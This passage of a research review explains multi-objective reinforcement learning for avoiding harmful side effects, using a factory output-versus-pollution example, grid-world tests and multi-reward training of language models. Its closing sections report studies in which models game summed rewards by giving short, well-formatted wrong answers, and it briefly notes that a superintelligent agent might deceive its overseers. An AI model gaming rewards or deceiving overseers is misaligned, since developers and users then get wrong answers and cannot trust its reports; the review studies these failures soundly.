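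Results from 2026 are mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that an agent dividing resources among products performed about as well when the number of objectives quadrupled, given a large enough network and enough training. This was a simple case in which each objective depended on a different product. Calculating the true front would have taken too much computation, so the benchmark used the share of resources allocated as an estimate of how close the agent came to it. Training can be slow even with few objectives if the task is complicated. In tests on simulated robots, *Momba* (2026) reports that one existing method took more than 120 hours for 300,000 training steps. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reusing past experience under different weights raised hypervolume in most of six robot tasks, but each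 task had only two objectives.

### Why the front includes very harmful policies

Full production would stay on the Pareto front even if it released 10,000 units of pollution a week, because no other plan matches its output. A policy with less task reward cannot dominate one with the highest possible task reward, no matter how much damage the higher-reward policy does.

The only exception is when two policies tie for the highest task reward. Full production dominates a wasteful version with the same output of 10 but more pollution, at 12. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls a policy like the wasteful one *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every objective. If the wasteful version produced 10.01 units of output, it would be fully Pareto-optimal.

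Listing more harms makes Pareto-optimality an even weaker test. On output and pollution alone, the cleaner process dominates a process with output 4 and pollution 7. If the owners also list groundwater use, and the dirtier process draws 3 units while the cleaner one draws 9, neither dominates the other and the dirtier process joins the front. A new objective can add policies to the front, but it can remove a policy only if that policy tied with another on all the old objectives. The owners need the groundwater figure to protect the farmers, but including it leaves them with more policies to reject.

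### What people can learn from the front

The front shows how much each reduction in harm would cost. For two weeks at the factory, the five values that Pareto Q-learning kept are:

| Plan for two weeks | Output | Pollution | Output given up per unit of pollution prevented, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full production twice | 20 | 20 | – |
| Full production, then cleaner process | 14 | 15 | 1.2 |
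| Full production, then shutdown | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Cleaner process, then shutdown | 4 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Shutdown twice | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The second and fourth cuts in pollution require a smaller sacrifice than the ones before them. A designer who chose a weight before training might never discover this.

*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) proposes a similar tool for governments in an epidemic. The tool finds policies for a range of weights on public health and economic losses, then simulates each one to show policymakers the likely losses, with uncertainty ranges, before they choose.

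Hayes and colleagues give some evidence that looking at several policies helps. In their example, engineers wanted a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly. One study used a single scalar reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several utility functions and found better policies. This doesn't show that the agent needed a vector reward, because engineers can also compare the results of several scalar rewards.

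Owners whose priorities change can switch to another policy on the front without retraining the agent, but switching can still be expensive. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a government that changes its plans for buying military equipment and may then have to pay penalties and retrain staff.

### The review-and-adjust cycle

Vamplew and colleagues want people to keep revising their choice after an agent is in use. Their review-and-adjust cycle has three phases, followed by a review:

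1. *Learning or planning.* The agent computes a set of optimal policies for all the utility functions that people might have.
2. *Selection.* The agent, possibly with feedback from users, selects the policy that best fits the current utility function.
3. *Execution.* The agent follows that policy.
4. *Review.* An overseer examines the outcome, either after an incident or as part of a regular inspection.

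The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the factory's controller predicted the pollution correctly but the owners dislike the result, they can select another policy without retraining. If the controller underestimated the pollution, it needs more training. If a farmer's well runs dry and nobody had listed groundwater as an objective, the designers have to add it.

Vamplew and colleagues also want the agent to recognize when it is too uncertain about a trade-off. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The controller should ask a responsible person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the controller may have to act at once and report its decision for later review.

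The cycle is a sensible way to correct a bad choice of weights, and separate entries make it easier to tell a bad choice from a bad prediction. It helps much less with unlisted harms such as the dry well, because someone has to notice them first, and the damage may be permanent by then. The first phase is also very demanding, because the number of trade-offs grows quickly. The overseer could be a human, another AI or the agent itself, though an agent reviewing its own work is a weak safeguard. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, but argue that trying to oversee it is still better than not trying, and that separate objectives would make the agent more transparent.

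### Whether people choose well

There is little direct evidence on whether people choose well from a Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues consider it an open question how to clearly present solutions with many objectives, and Deschamps and colleagues note that a front with more than three objectives is hard to visualize. Software can help by asking users to compare a few policies and estimating their preferences from the answers.

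Even two objectives may leave out something important. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) changed the submarine benchmark so that policies with similar travel times and treasure values sent the submarine in opposite directions. One side of the map might be international waters, where the risk is higher, but a user looking only at the two values couldn't tell which way the submarine would go. Similarly, two factory plans could have the same output and pollution but discharge their waste into different rivers.

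Mone and colleagues propose recording how each policy behaves and flagging pairs that have similar values but very different behaviour. In their tests, they recorded 50 runs of each policy and used a neural network to summarize what the agent did. Flagging these pairs could help people discover a harm that nobody listed. But the method can't determine whether a difference in behaviour matters, and Mone and colleagues didn't test whether it helps people choose better policies.

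A more basic problem is that the person choosing may not be the person harmed. Vamplew and colleagues write that engineers "do not own the utility of the system's deployment". That is a good reason for engineers not to make the decision, but giving it to the factory's owners doesn't help the farmers. The owners can study the whole front, understand what full production does to the river, and still choose it because they keep the profits.

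Hayes and colleagues offer a better model in their reservoir example, where they want representatives of the affected groups to examine the trade-offs with the operator. For the factory, this would mean showing the table to the people downstream or to a regulator. They could then see that the owners had refused to give up 6 units of output to prevent 5 units of pollution, and could argue about whether that was reasonable. They would also need some power over the decision, since otherwise the owners could listen to them and still run full production.

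## Rules for choosing one policy, and their results in side-effect tests

Even if the factory's owners and the people downstream agree on how much output a cleaner river is worth, the controller needs a rule it can apply every Monday without asking them. A weighted sum is one such rule, but no set of weights selects the cleaner process. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes two alternatives: combining the values into one number in some other way, or comparing the vectors directly.

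Researchers have tested both kinds of rule on agents that can cause side effects, and the results depend heavily on which agents they used for comparison. Only a comparison with an agent whose scalar reward includes the same harm can support the claim that vector-valued objectives prevent externalities.

### Putting the harm first, up to a threshold

*Lexicographic ordering with thresholds* ranks the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a level that counts as good enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by capping each value at its threshold τᵢ and then comparing the capped values in order. A value vector u ranks above v if

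min(uᵢ, τᵢ) > min(vᵢ, τᵢ)

at the first objective i where the two sides differ. The last objective has no cap.

Suppose the factory's owners put avoiding pollution first, with a threshold of −6, and output second. The capped pollution values are −10 for full production and −6 for both the cleaner process and a shutdown. The thresholded rule eliminates full production, then chooses the cleaner process over a shutdown because it has more output. A strict limit of 6 units gives the same result here. But if every plan exceeded 6 units, a strict limit would rule out all of them, while the thresholded rule would pick the least polluting one.

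A learner usually applies the rule one action at a time. It estimates a separate value for each objective, keeps the actions that are good enough on the most important one, and chooses among those by the next most important. These estimates can conflict because each depends on what the agent will do later. *gTLO* (2022) describes a version that updates each objective's estimate as if the next action will be the best one for that objective alone. Such a learner would estimate that using the cleaner process in the first of two weeks leads to a total of 14 units of output and 5 of pollution. The output figure assumes full production in the second week and the pollution figure assumes a shutdown, so no plan achieves both. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduces this problem by considering only next actions that the more important objectives allow.

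### Putting the task first, with some slack

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, reverse the order. Their agent puts its task first and may give up a limited amount of task reward, called the *slack*, to reduce harm. If V(π) is the expected task reward of policy π, V* is the highest possible task reward and δ is the slack, the agent chooses the least harmful policy that satisfies

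V(π) ≥ V* − δ

Tercan and Prabhu use a journey to explain the difference between slack and a threshold. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" is slack.

For the factory's weekly plan, the best possible output is 10. If the slack is below 6, the controller has to choose full production. From 6 up to just under 10 it chooses the cleaner process, and at 10 it shuts down. With a slack of 5 it would choose full production even if that released 10,000 units of pollution, because slack limits the loss of output but not the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harms.

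One proposed way to set the slack is to have a planner solve the task twice, once normally and once with every harmful action forbidden. The difference in task reward is the least slack that avoids the harm entirely. For the factory this is 10, its whole output, so the owners would probably reject it and choose a lower figure. The agent will give up as much reward as the slack allows to reduce harm, however small the reduction. If the cleaner process emitted only 0.01 units, a controller with a slack of 10 would still shut the factory down to prevent them.

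Slack is harder to apply over a long series of decisions. To make sure the total loss stays within δ, the planner allows each action to lose at most (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.95 and a slack of 10, each action can lose at most 0.5 units. The controller could never run the cleaner process, even for a single week, although that would reduce output by only 6 units. Tercan and Prabhu note that slacks small enough to provide a guarantee are generally too small to reflect what users want.

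### A limit with an adjustable price

Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes one objective while keeping another within a limit. For the factory, the learner could maximize average output while average pollution stays at or below 6. The usual method combines the two with a *multiplier* λ:

L(π, λ) = output(π) − λ(pollution(π) − 6)

The multiplier works as a price on pollution. The controller picks the best plan at the current price, and the learner then adjusts the price according to how far pollution was from the limit:

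λ ← max(0, λ + η(pollution − 6))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The table shows five weeks with η at 0.05 and a starting price of 0.95.

| Week | Price of pollution | Best plan at that price | Pollution | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Full production | 10 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.15 | Shutdown | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | Full production | 10 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Shutdown | 0 | −0.30 |
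| 5 | 0.75 | Full production | 10 | +0.20 |

In the sixth week the price is 0.95 again and the cycle repeats. The factory runs at full production 60% of the time, which is the best policy when the average is limited to 6. The price moves around 1, the shadow price of the limit. If the owners raised the limit from 6 to 7, the factory could run at full production 70% of the time and gain one unit of output a week.

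This method is useful when people know how much pollution a river can take but not what it will cost to stay below that level, the case in which Weitzman's analysis favours limits. The controller maximizes a scalar each week, but during training the learner needs pollution as a separate entry to compare with the limit. Overman and Bayati's penalty weight, which rises after each observed harm, works similarly.

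If the fish die in any week when pollution exceeds 6 units, the owners have limited the wrong quantity. They could instead count only the units above 6 each week and allow none of them. Full production exceeds the weekly limit by 4 units, so the penalty per excess unit rises each time the controller chooses it. Once the penalty passes 1.5, full production is worth less than the cleaner process, so the controller runs the cleaner process every week. That process has no excess pollution, so the penalty stops changing.

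### Penalties that grow faster than the harm

Another approach transforms each objective with a curved function before adding the results:

g(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The functions are *concave*, so each further unit of a good adds no more than the one before, and each further unit of harm subtracts at least as much. Smith and colleagues call this *soft maximin* because it gives extra weight to whichever objective is doing worst while still counting the others.

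One function leaves the task reward unchanged and squares the harm. For the factory, this gives output minus k times the square of pollution.

| Weekly plan | Reward | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full production | 10 − 100k | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Cleaner process | 4 − 25k | 2.75 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cleaner process is the best plan when k is between 0.08 and 0.16. The first 5 units of pollution add 25k to the penalty and the next 5 add 75k, so it can be worth preventing the second five while accepting the first. With a constant penalty per unit, each five would add the same amount.

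The designer still has to choose k, and with a curved function this choice can be hidden in the units of measurement. Smith and colleagues' most successful function turns a gain of x into ln(x + 1) and a loss of x into 1 − eˣ. If the factory applies it to the pollution figures in the table, the cleaner process scores 1.6 − 147.4 and full production scores far lower, so the controller shuts the factory down. The cleaner process scores highest if engineers measure pollution in tens of units, so that full production emits 1 and the cleaner process 0.5, but full production scores highest if they measure it in hundreds. Smith and colleagues suggest that designers could scale each objective first, but left this for later work.

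### Whether the vector or the curve does the work

The squared penalty selects a plan that no weighted sum can, but it is also a scalar reward, like the owners' penalty on pollution above 6 units. So for a single decision, the penalty can select this plan because it is nonlinear, and keeping the objectives as a vector adds nothing.

When the controller makes several decisions, it matters whether it applies the curve before or after adding up the harm. Running the cleaner process for two weeks emits 5 units each week, while full production followed by a shutdown emits 10 and then none. If the controller squares each week's pollution and adds the results, it gets 50 for the first plan and 100 for the second. If it adds first and then squares, it gets 100 for both. A scalar reward can square each week's figure, which is right when a single bad week can kill the fish. For a poison that builds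 up in the riverbed, the designer may want to square the total, which requires the controller to keep a running total of pollution separate from output.

An agent whose choices depend on that total of past rewards must keep receiving rewards after training ends, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. In their example, an agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random. It then chooses which of the two to add, and its utility is the lower of its two totals. If it saw the first reward, it can always reach (4, 4), for a utility of 4; otherwise, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

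Replacing the missing signal with a prediction doesn't help here, because the best prediction of the first reward is (2, 2) whichever reward occurred. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that designers who expect to lose the signal train the agent on predicted rewards from the start. In a version of the example with a safe alternative, an agent trained this way takes a guaranteed (3, 3) instead of the gamble. The problem is realistic because engineers often train robots with motion sensors or thermal cameras that the finished robot won't have.

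A scalar learner also needs the reward signal after training if its designer has added the season's total pollution to the state, although Vamplew and Foale present this need as a difference between learning with several objectives and ordinary reinforcement learning. A factory that removed its pollution meter after training couldn't enforce a limit on that total with either form of reward.

### An impact reward that refunds repairs

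The best-known tests of these rules on side effects come from Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their agents had one reward for the task and another for avoiding impact. Like relative reachability, the impact reward covers harms that nobody listed. It uses a *potential* Φ(s), which is highest when the surroundings are as the agent found them and falls as the agent disturbs them. When the agent moves from state s to s′, its impact reward is the change in potential:

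Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that opens a door might lose one point and get it back when it closes the door. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the potential Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so the agent can't profit by repeatedly opening and closing the door. The current state also determines how much the agent has lost so far, so the agent doesn't have to remember past impact rewards. Engineers had already used potentials to help agents learn. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes adding a potential-based reward to the ordinary one to guide exploration.

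Vamplew, Foale and colleagues compared several lexicographic rules with a single-objective learner and scored every agent on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The single-objective learner received only the task reward, so any advantage the lexicographic agents had over it could come from their extra information about impact. The comparison therefore supports the listing claim but provides no evidence for the vector claim.

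### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with a scalar baseline that did receive the impact reward. They used four small grid worlds:

- *Breakable Bottles*: the agent has to deliver two bottles along a short corridor. It can carry both at once, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one at each tile, and a dropped bottle breaks. Each bottle left on the floor takes 50 points off the hidden score.
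- *Unbreakable Bottles*: the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops.
- *Sokoban*: as in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner. The hidden score falls by 25 for each wall the box ends up touching.
- *Doors*: the agent can go through two doors and leave them open in 6 moves, close them behind it in 8, or walk around in 10. Leaving a door open costs 10 hidden points.

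The bottle worlds have since become a public benchmark, and the Farama Foundation's *breakable bottles* page lists a reward vector with three entries.

Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated this 100 times. They also multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100. One agent added its estimates for the task and the impact, so for that agent this scaling is the same as changing a weight. The table gives average hidden scores during training, where higher is better.

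| World | Sum with equal weights | Sum with impact weighted 100 times | Thresholded rule, impact first | Logarithmic and exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.76 | 27.42 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.86 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

With equal weights, the weighted sum does badly in Doors and Sokoban, and the other rules seem to have an advantage. With impact weighted 100 times as heavily, the sum does at least as well as the thresholded rule in all four worlds. It also comes close to the curved function in three of them and does far better in Sokoban. The equally weighted sum failed mainly because it gave harm much too little weight. It counts one unit of impact the same as one step of the agent's time, whereas the hidden score counts it as 10 to 50 points.

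These worlds can't test whether agents need more than a weighted sum, because the hidden score is itself a weighted sum of task and impact. They have no equivalent of the cleaner process, which owners may want but can't get with any choice of weights. A weight of 100 is also easier to find after seeing the scores than before, though Vamplew, Foale and colleagues had tuned their thresholds for these worlds too.

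One clear advantage of the thresholded rule is that it tolerates changes in the scale of the task reward. When Smith and colleagues multiplied that reward by factors from 0.01 to 100, the rule's score in Sokoban stayed between 10.76 and 10.88. The weighted sum scored 10.82 at the lowest factor and about −15 at all the others. A designer who uses a threshold therefore doesn't need to know how valuable the task is compared with the harm, and a larger task reward won't make the agent start pushing boxes into corners. However, the threshold has to match the scale of the harm. When the impact reward shrank to a tenth of its size and the threshold stayed the same, the thresholded agent's score also fell to about −15.

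The curved function's best result was in Doors, where it scored 8.29 after the impact reward shrank to a tenth. The weighted sum never scored above 5.75 there at any setting. This is the best evidence in these tests that a curve can help an agent that already has the harm signal, but it concerns mistakes made during training. After training, the best curved function and the thresholded rule differed very little.

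Smith and colleagues also applied the same curves to each individual reward, rather than to the agent's estimates of its total reward. Adding the results gives an ordinary scalar reward that contains the same harm signal. The logarithmic and exponential function then lost its advantage over the thresholded rule in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than it in Doors. They had argued that the two methods would eventually lead to the same values, but this isn't true in general when rewards accumulate over many steps. Applied to single rewards, the function shrinks the reward for reaching the goal from 50 to about 4 and raises the penalty for each step from 1 to 1.7, so it may simply have given the agent a worse objective. The result is evidence against applying a curve designed for totals to individual rewards. A different scalar reward could still work well, since the weighted sum did well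 in Breakable Bottles with a higher weight on impact.

### Agents that stop acting

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that lexicographic rules can go wrong when an agent's estimates are noisy. Suppose the factory's controller correctly estimates that the cleaner process emits 5 units, but a few unusual readings push the estimate up to 6.1. Under a threshold of 6, a shutdown then ranks first, and the controller gives up 4 units of output because of a small error. After that it rarely runs the cleaner process, so it gets few new readings to correct the mistake. With the squared penalty and k at 0.1, the same error would lower the cleaner process's score from 1.5 to about 0.3, and the controller would still choose it. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* predicts that noise will be an even greater problem for agents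 that use neural networks, because the network adds its own errors.

The thresholded agent could also get stuck in Breakable Bottles. If it picked up two bottles while exploring, it couldn't put one down, and every step towards the destination risked dropping one. The agent stopped making progress because avoiding impact came first, so no amount of lost time could justify the risk. In some runs its task score levelled off after about 2,000 episodes and recovered only at around 4,000, when it was exploring less and no longer got into that position. Smith and colleagues found that their smooth function also did worse in this world when they rounded the values to make it jump in steps. This supports their view that a gradual penalty is easier to learn from than a sudden threshold.

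Standing still with two bottles is fairly safe, and a person could come and take one of them. A self-driving car that stopped on a motorway because every available action carried some risk would be much more dangerous.

A threshold on the task objective can also make an agent ignore side effects or never finish the task. Tercan and Prabhu built a maze in which an agent's first objective was to reach a goal and its second was to avoid bad tiles. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a threshold of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, a move that reaches the goal is worth 1, but a move one step earlier is worth only 0.9, which is below the threshold. The agent therefore considers only the first objective almost everywhere and takes the shortest route, which crosses the bad tiles. If later rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), every move that keeps the goal within reach is worth 1, so the agent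 can avoid bad tiles forever without reaching the goal.

Tercan and Prabhu's method adjusts the whole policy instead of choosing actions one at a time. At each step, the learner finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and changes the policy in a direction that improves it. If that direction would make a more important objective worse, the learner adjusts the direction to prevent this. In their maze tests, they counted a run as successful if its policy met the objectives in 90% of test episodes. When avoiding bad tiles was the top priority, 7 of 10 runs succeeded, and when reaching the goal was, 4 of 10 did. The method is still unreliable, but it improves on older thresholded methods, which fail in these mazes. Tercan and Prabhu didn't compare it with a scalar reward that penalized the bad tiles.

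### Slack when the agent has to learn about the harm

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) tested slack on agents that didn't know in advance what was harmful. In one task, a robot had to push a box across a room quickly, but pushing it over a rug dirtied the rug. In the other, a car splashed pedestrians if it drove fast through puddles. The agent learned about the harm by exploring or from people, for instance by asking whether particular actions were acceptable. It then trained a model to predict the harm of actions it hadn't asked about, and planned again with that harm as a second objective.

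The scalar baseline maximized the task reward minus 0.8 times the harm, and Saisubramanian and colleagues gave it a model of the harm learned from the same kind of feedback. It did poorly however much feedback they allowed, whereas the agent with slack greatly reduced the harm after 500 questions. With a perfect model of the harm, the scalar agent did much better and sometimes came close to an agent that had known about the harm from the start.

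This is better evidence for a separate entry than the grid-world results, because both agents had similar information. Slack probably helped because it tolerates errors in the predicted size of the harm. Suppose going around the rug takes 6 extra steps and dirtying it has a penalty of 10. At a weight of 0.8, the scalar agent counts the damage as 8 steps and goes around. If its model underestimates the penalty as 5, it counts the damage as 4 steps and pushes the box over the rug. An agent with 6 steps of slack goes around as long as its model predicts any harm.

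The comparison still favoured slack in one respect. Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack high enough to avoid all harm, but tried no weight above 0.9 for the scalar agent. A scalar agent with a weight of 2 might also have gone around the rug. In both tasks, the detours typically worsened the result on the main objective by less than 15%, so the tests don't show how slack performs when preventing harm requires a large sacrifice.

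Neither agent could protect things it had no information about. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed floor type from the robot's description of the room, the robot couldn't tell where the rugs were, so feedback about dirty rugs was much less useful.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended slack to groups of agents whose actions are harmful in combination. Agents that coordinated did less harm than agents that didn't, but this tested cooperation, not the form of the reward.

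### Lexicographic agents against constrained agents

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues trained agents to minimize a safety cost and to consider the task reward only among the safest policies. They argue that this suits a designer who wants the safest possible agent but doesn't know how safe it can be, so can't set a limit on the cost. They compared these agents with three constrained methods that received the same cost signal, running each method ten times in each of three simulated worlds.

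In a task where a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe area, the lexicographic version of Q-learning was among the safer agents and earned about as much reward as agents with no safety constraint. In a large grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest agent but earned no reward. The grid moved the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, so crossing it was always somewhat risky, and an agent that puts safety strictly first will not take that risk to earn reward. Two other lexicographic agents, which adjusted the policy directly, were about as safe in this grid as the better of the constrained methods and earned more reward.

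All these methods had information about the cost, so the differences between them come from the rule or the learning method and don't show that the reward has to be a vector when the agent acts. In fact, the two agents that directly adjusted the policy combined their objectives in a weighted sum at every update. As in constrained learning, the algorithm changed the weights during training based on the agent's performance on each objective, which required receiving the signals separately. Skalse and colleagues left open whether a fixed penalty on the cost would have worked as well.

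The third test environment was a busy road junction, where an agent earned 10 points for getting a car to its destination and received a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every agent, lexicographic or constrained, collided about as often as one that acted at random. Skalse and colleagues write that the lexicographic agents "fail gracefully", because they still learned to reach their destination more often. But an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions shouldn't be driving, and the lexicographic rule keeps it driving because it moves on to the second objective when it can't improve the first.

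## Language models trained or scored on several rewards

The agents in those driving and grid-world tests learned from scratch, whereas a language model can already write code and send email before reinforcement learning starts. Developers use rewards to change how it does so, and they usually reward it for more than one thing. A model that solves maths problems might earn one reward for a correct answer, another for using the required format and a third for keeping the answer short. These rewards form a vector, but developers usually add them into a single number before the model learns from them.

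### How the rewards become one number

A common training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and a program or another model scores each one. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers with several rewards generally add them up for each answer and compute the advantage from the total.

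A single reward can already combine several qualities before developers add it to other rewards. A program can check a calculation or run code, but it can't check whether an answer is helpful, so developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The model's single score mixes whatever influenced those people, such as accuracy, politeness and length, and these are hard to separate afterwards. Developers who instead add a correctness reward to a length reward can keep both scores.

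### The case for separate rewards

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compressing many values into one score, and they recommend making the reward more detailed. Some datasets now rate each answer on several qualities instead of recording one overall preference. Some developers score every step of a solution, so that a model can't earn full marks by reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. Others replace the overall grade with a checklist written for each question.

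Most of these methods still combine the separate scores into one number. For example, ArmoRM, a reward model that the survey cites, scores several qualities separately and then combines the scores with learned weights. The methods therefore support the listing claim, that a model behaves better when its reward accounts for more of what people want, but they don't show that the parts of the reward have to stay separate.

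Song (2026) argues in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that a single score lets a model improve on the easiest goals while getting worse on the others, but warns that training on several objectives is slower and less stable. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a weighted sum can let a very helpful answer offset a severe safety violation. They want developers to keep a vector of objectives and treat some of them as strict priorities. A weighted sum can allow that offset, but a large enough penalty for the violation prevents it if helpfulness scores have an upper limit.

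Bao and colleagues also gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the answers handled the difficulty properly, for instance by asking whether the user had authorization. They tested only finished models, so the result doesn't show that a scalar reward caused the failures.

Researchers had trained language models with separate limits before these surveys. In 2023 Ted Moskovitz and colleagues capped each component of a combined reward, because pushing a learned reward too far eventually produces answers people like less. That year Josef Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF, a method in which people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then maximizes the reward while keeping the cost within a limit.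 Both methods adjust a multiplier during training, much as the factory's price on pollution rises whenever pollution exceeds 6 units. Safe RLHF is close to what supporters of vector rewards have in mind because one of its entries measures harm, although it measures harm in what the model writes, not in what the model does to anybody's files.

### A total that rises while accuracy falls

Adding up individually reasonable rewards can lead to reward hacking. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted scores 2, which is more than the 1 scored by a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted.

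By training step 40, the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Its average total reward had risen from 1.445 at step 35 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy had fallen from 0.258 to 0.090. The rewards for format and length together (the total minus accuracy) had risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2.

Yuan and colleagues explain this in two stages. First, the sum hides which rewards an answer earned, so the model improves on format and length because it can earn those on almost any problem. Second, short answers become the norm. When a group of eight contains no correct answer, GRPO can't compare the wrong ones with a correct one, so the model gets no signal that accuracy would increase its reward. It could reach a total of 3 by also being accurate, but it rarely produces the correct answers it would need to learn from.

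### Weights that change during training

Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each reward i it tracks the recent average μᵢ, the standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the average Δᵢ. With the default settings, it then calculates three factors:

Sᵢ = ln(1 + exp(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)))

Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ

Pᵢ = ln(1 + exp(−5Δᵢ))

Here μ̄ is the average of the μᵢ. S is large when a reward lags behind the others, V is large when the reward is erratic, and P is large when the reward has stopped improving or is falling. AMRP multiplies the three factors and scales the results so that the weights average 1.

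Suppose a model gets 20% of answers right, earns the format and length rewards 95% of the time, and isn't improving on any of the three. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the weight on accuracy is about 2.78 and the other two weights are about 0.11 each. A correct answer that misses the format and length rewards then scores 2.78, while a wrong answer that earns both scores 0.22.

The table gives Yuan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged over three sets of competition problems. PPO is an older learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, so it doesn't depend on comparisons within a group.

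| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted twice as much | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.34 | 53.47 | 55.76 |

GRPO with equal weights left the model less accurate than before training. AMRP's adaptive weights made it more accurate, but its format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with equal weights. Equal weights had the higher average across the three scores, 75.35 against 66.75, so AMRP did better here only if accuracy matters most. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions with citations, AMRP improved both correctness and citations compared with equal weights. It gained less than a point on open-ended requests, where the rewards already tended to rise together.

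The PPO result suggests that summing the rewards wasn't the only cause of the accuracy loss. PPO used the same sum and lost less than two points of accuracy, though it didn't improve the length score either.

AMRP needs the separate reward scores to set its weights, but the model still learns from one weighted total at each step. AMRP also does not account for which reward matters most unless the designer supplies that information. This could be dangerous when a harm is rare. If a model leaves other people's files alone in 99% of its runs, the reward for doing so is close to its maximum, so AMRP would probably reduce its weight, even if the remaining 1% of runs do serious damage. Yuan and colleagues leave training for safety to future work.

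### Why the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, proved that the same failure follows from a few assumptions. In one of their examples, the task was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A model trained only on correctness used 205 tokens (pieces of words) and got the right answer, 4. A model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity used 8 tokens and answered 1.

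Their mathematical model has two rewards, each 0 or 1. Suppose one is for correctness and the other for brevity, and that an answerer can guess briefly, work the problem out, or do something that earns neither reward.

1. With probability η, guessing and working it out would each earn both rewards.
2. Otherwise, guessing earns the brevity reward for certain and the correctness reward never.
3. Otherwise, working it out earns the correctness reward with probability ρ and the brevity reward never.

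A rule f turns the two rewards into one. It is *symmetric* if swapping the rewards makes no difference, as with a plain sum. Guessing and working it out do equally well in the first case, so the expected advantage of guessing comes entirely from the others:

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(one reward) − f(no reward)]

Guessing has a higher expected score than working out the answer whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the rule gives a higher score for one reward than for none. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing is right 10% of the time and working out the answer is right 91% of the time. Guessing still has the higher expected sum of rewards, 1.10 against 1.01, because a guess is certain to earn the brevity reward, while working out the answer doesn't always earn the correctness reward.

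By the theorem, GRPO's average update then leads the model to guess every time, wherever it starts. In Li and colleagues' plot, a model that starts out working problems out 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time still ends up guessing.

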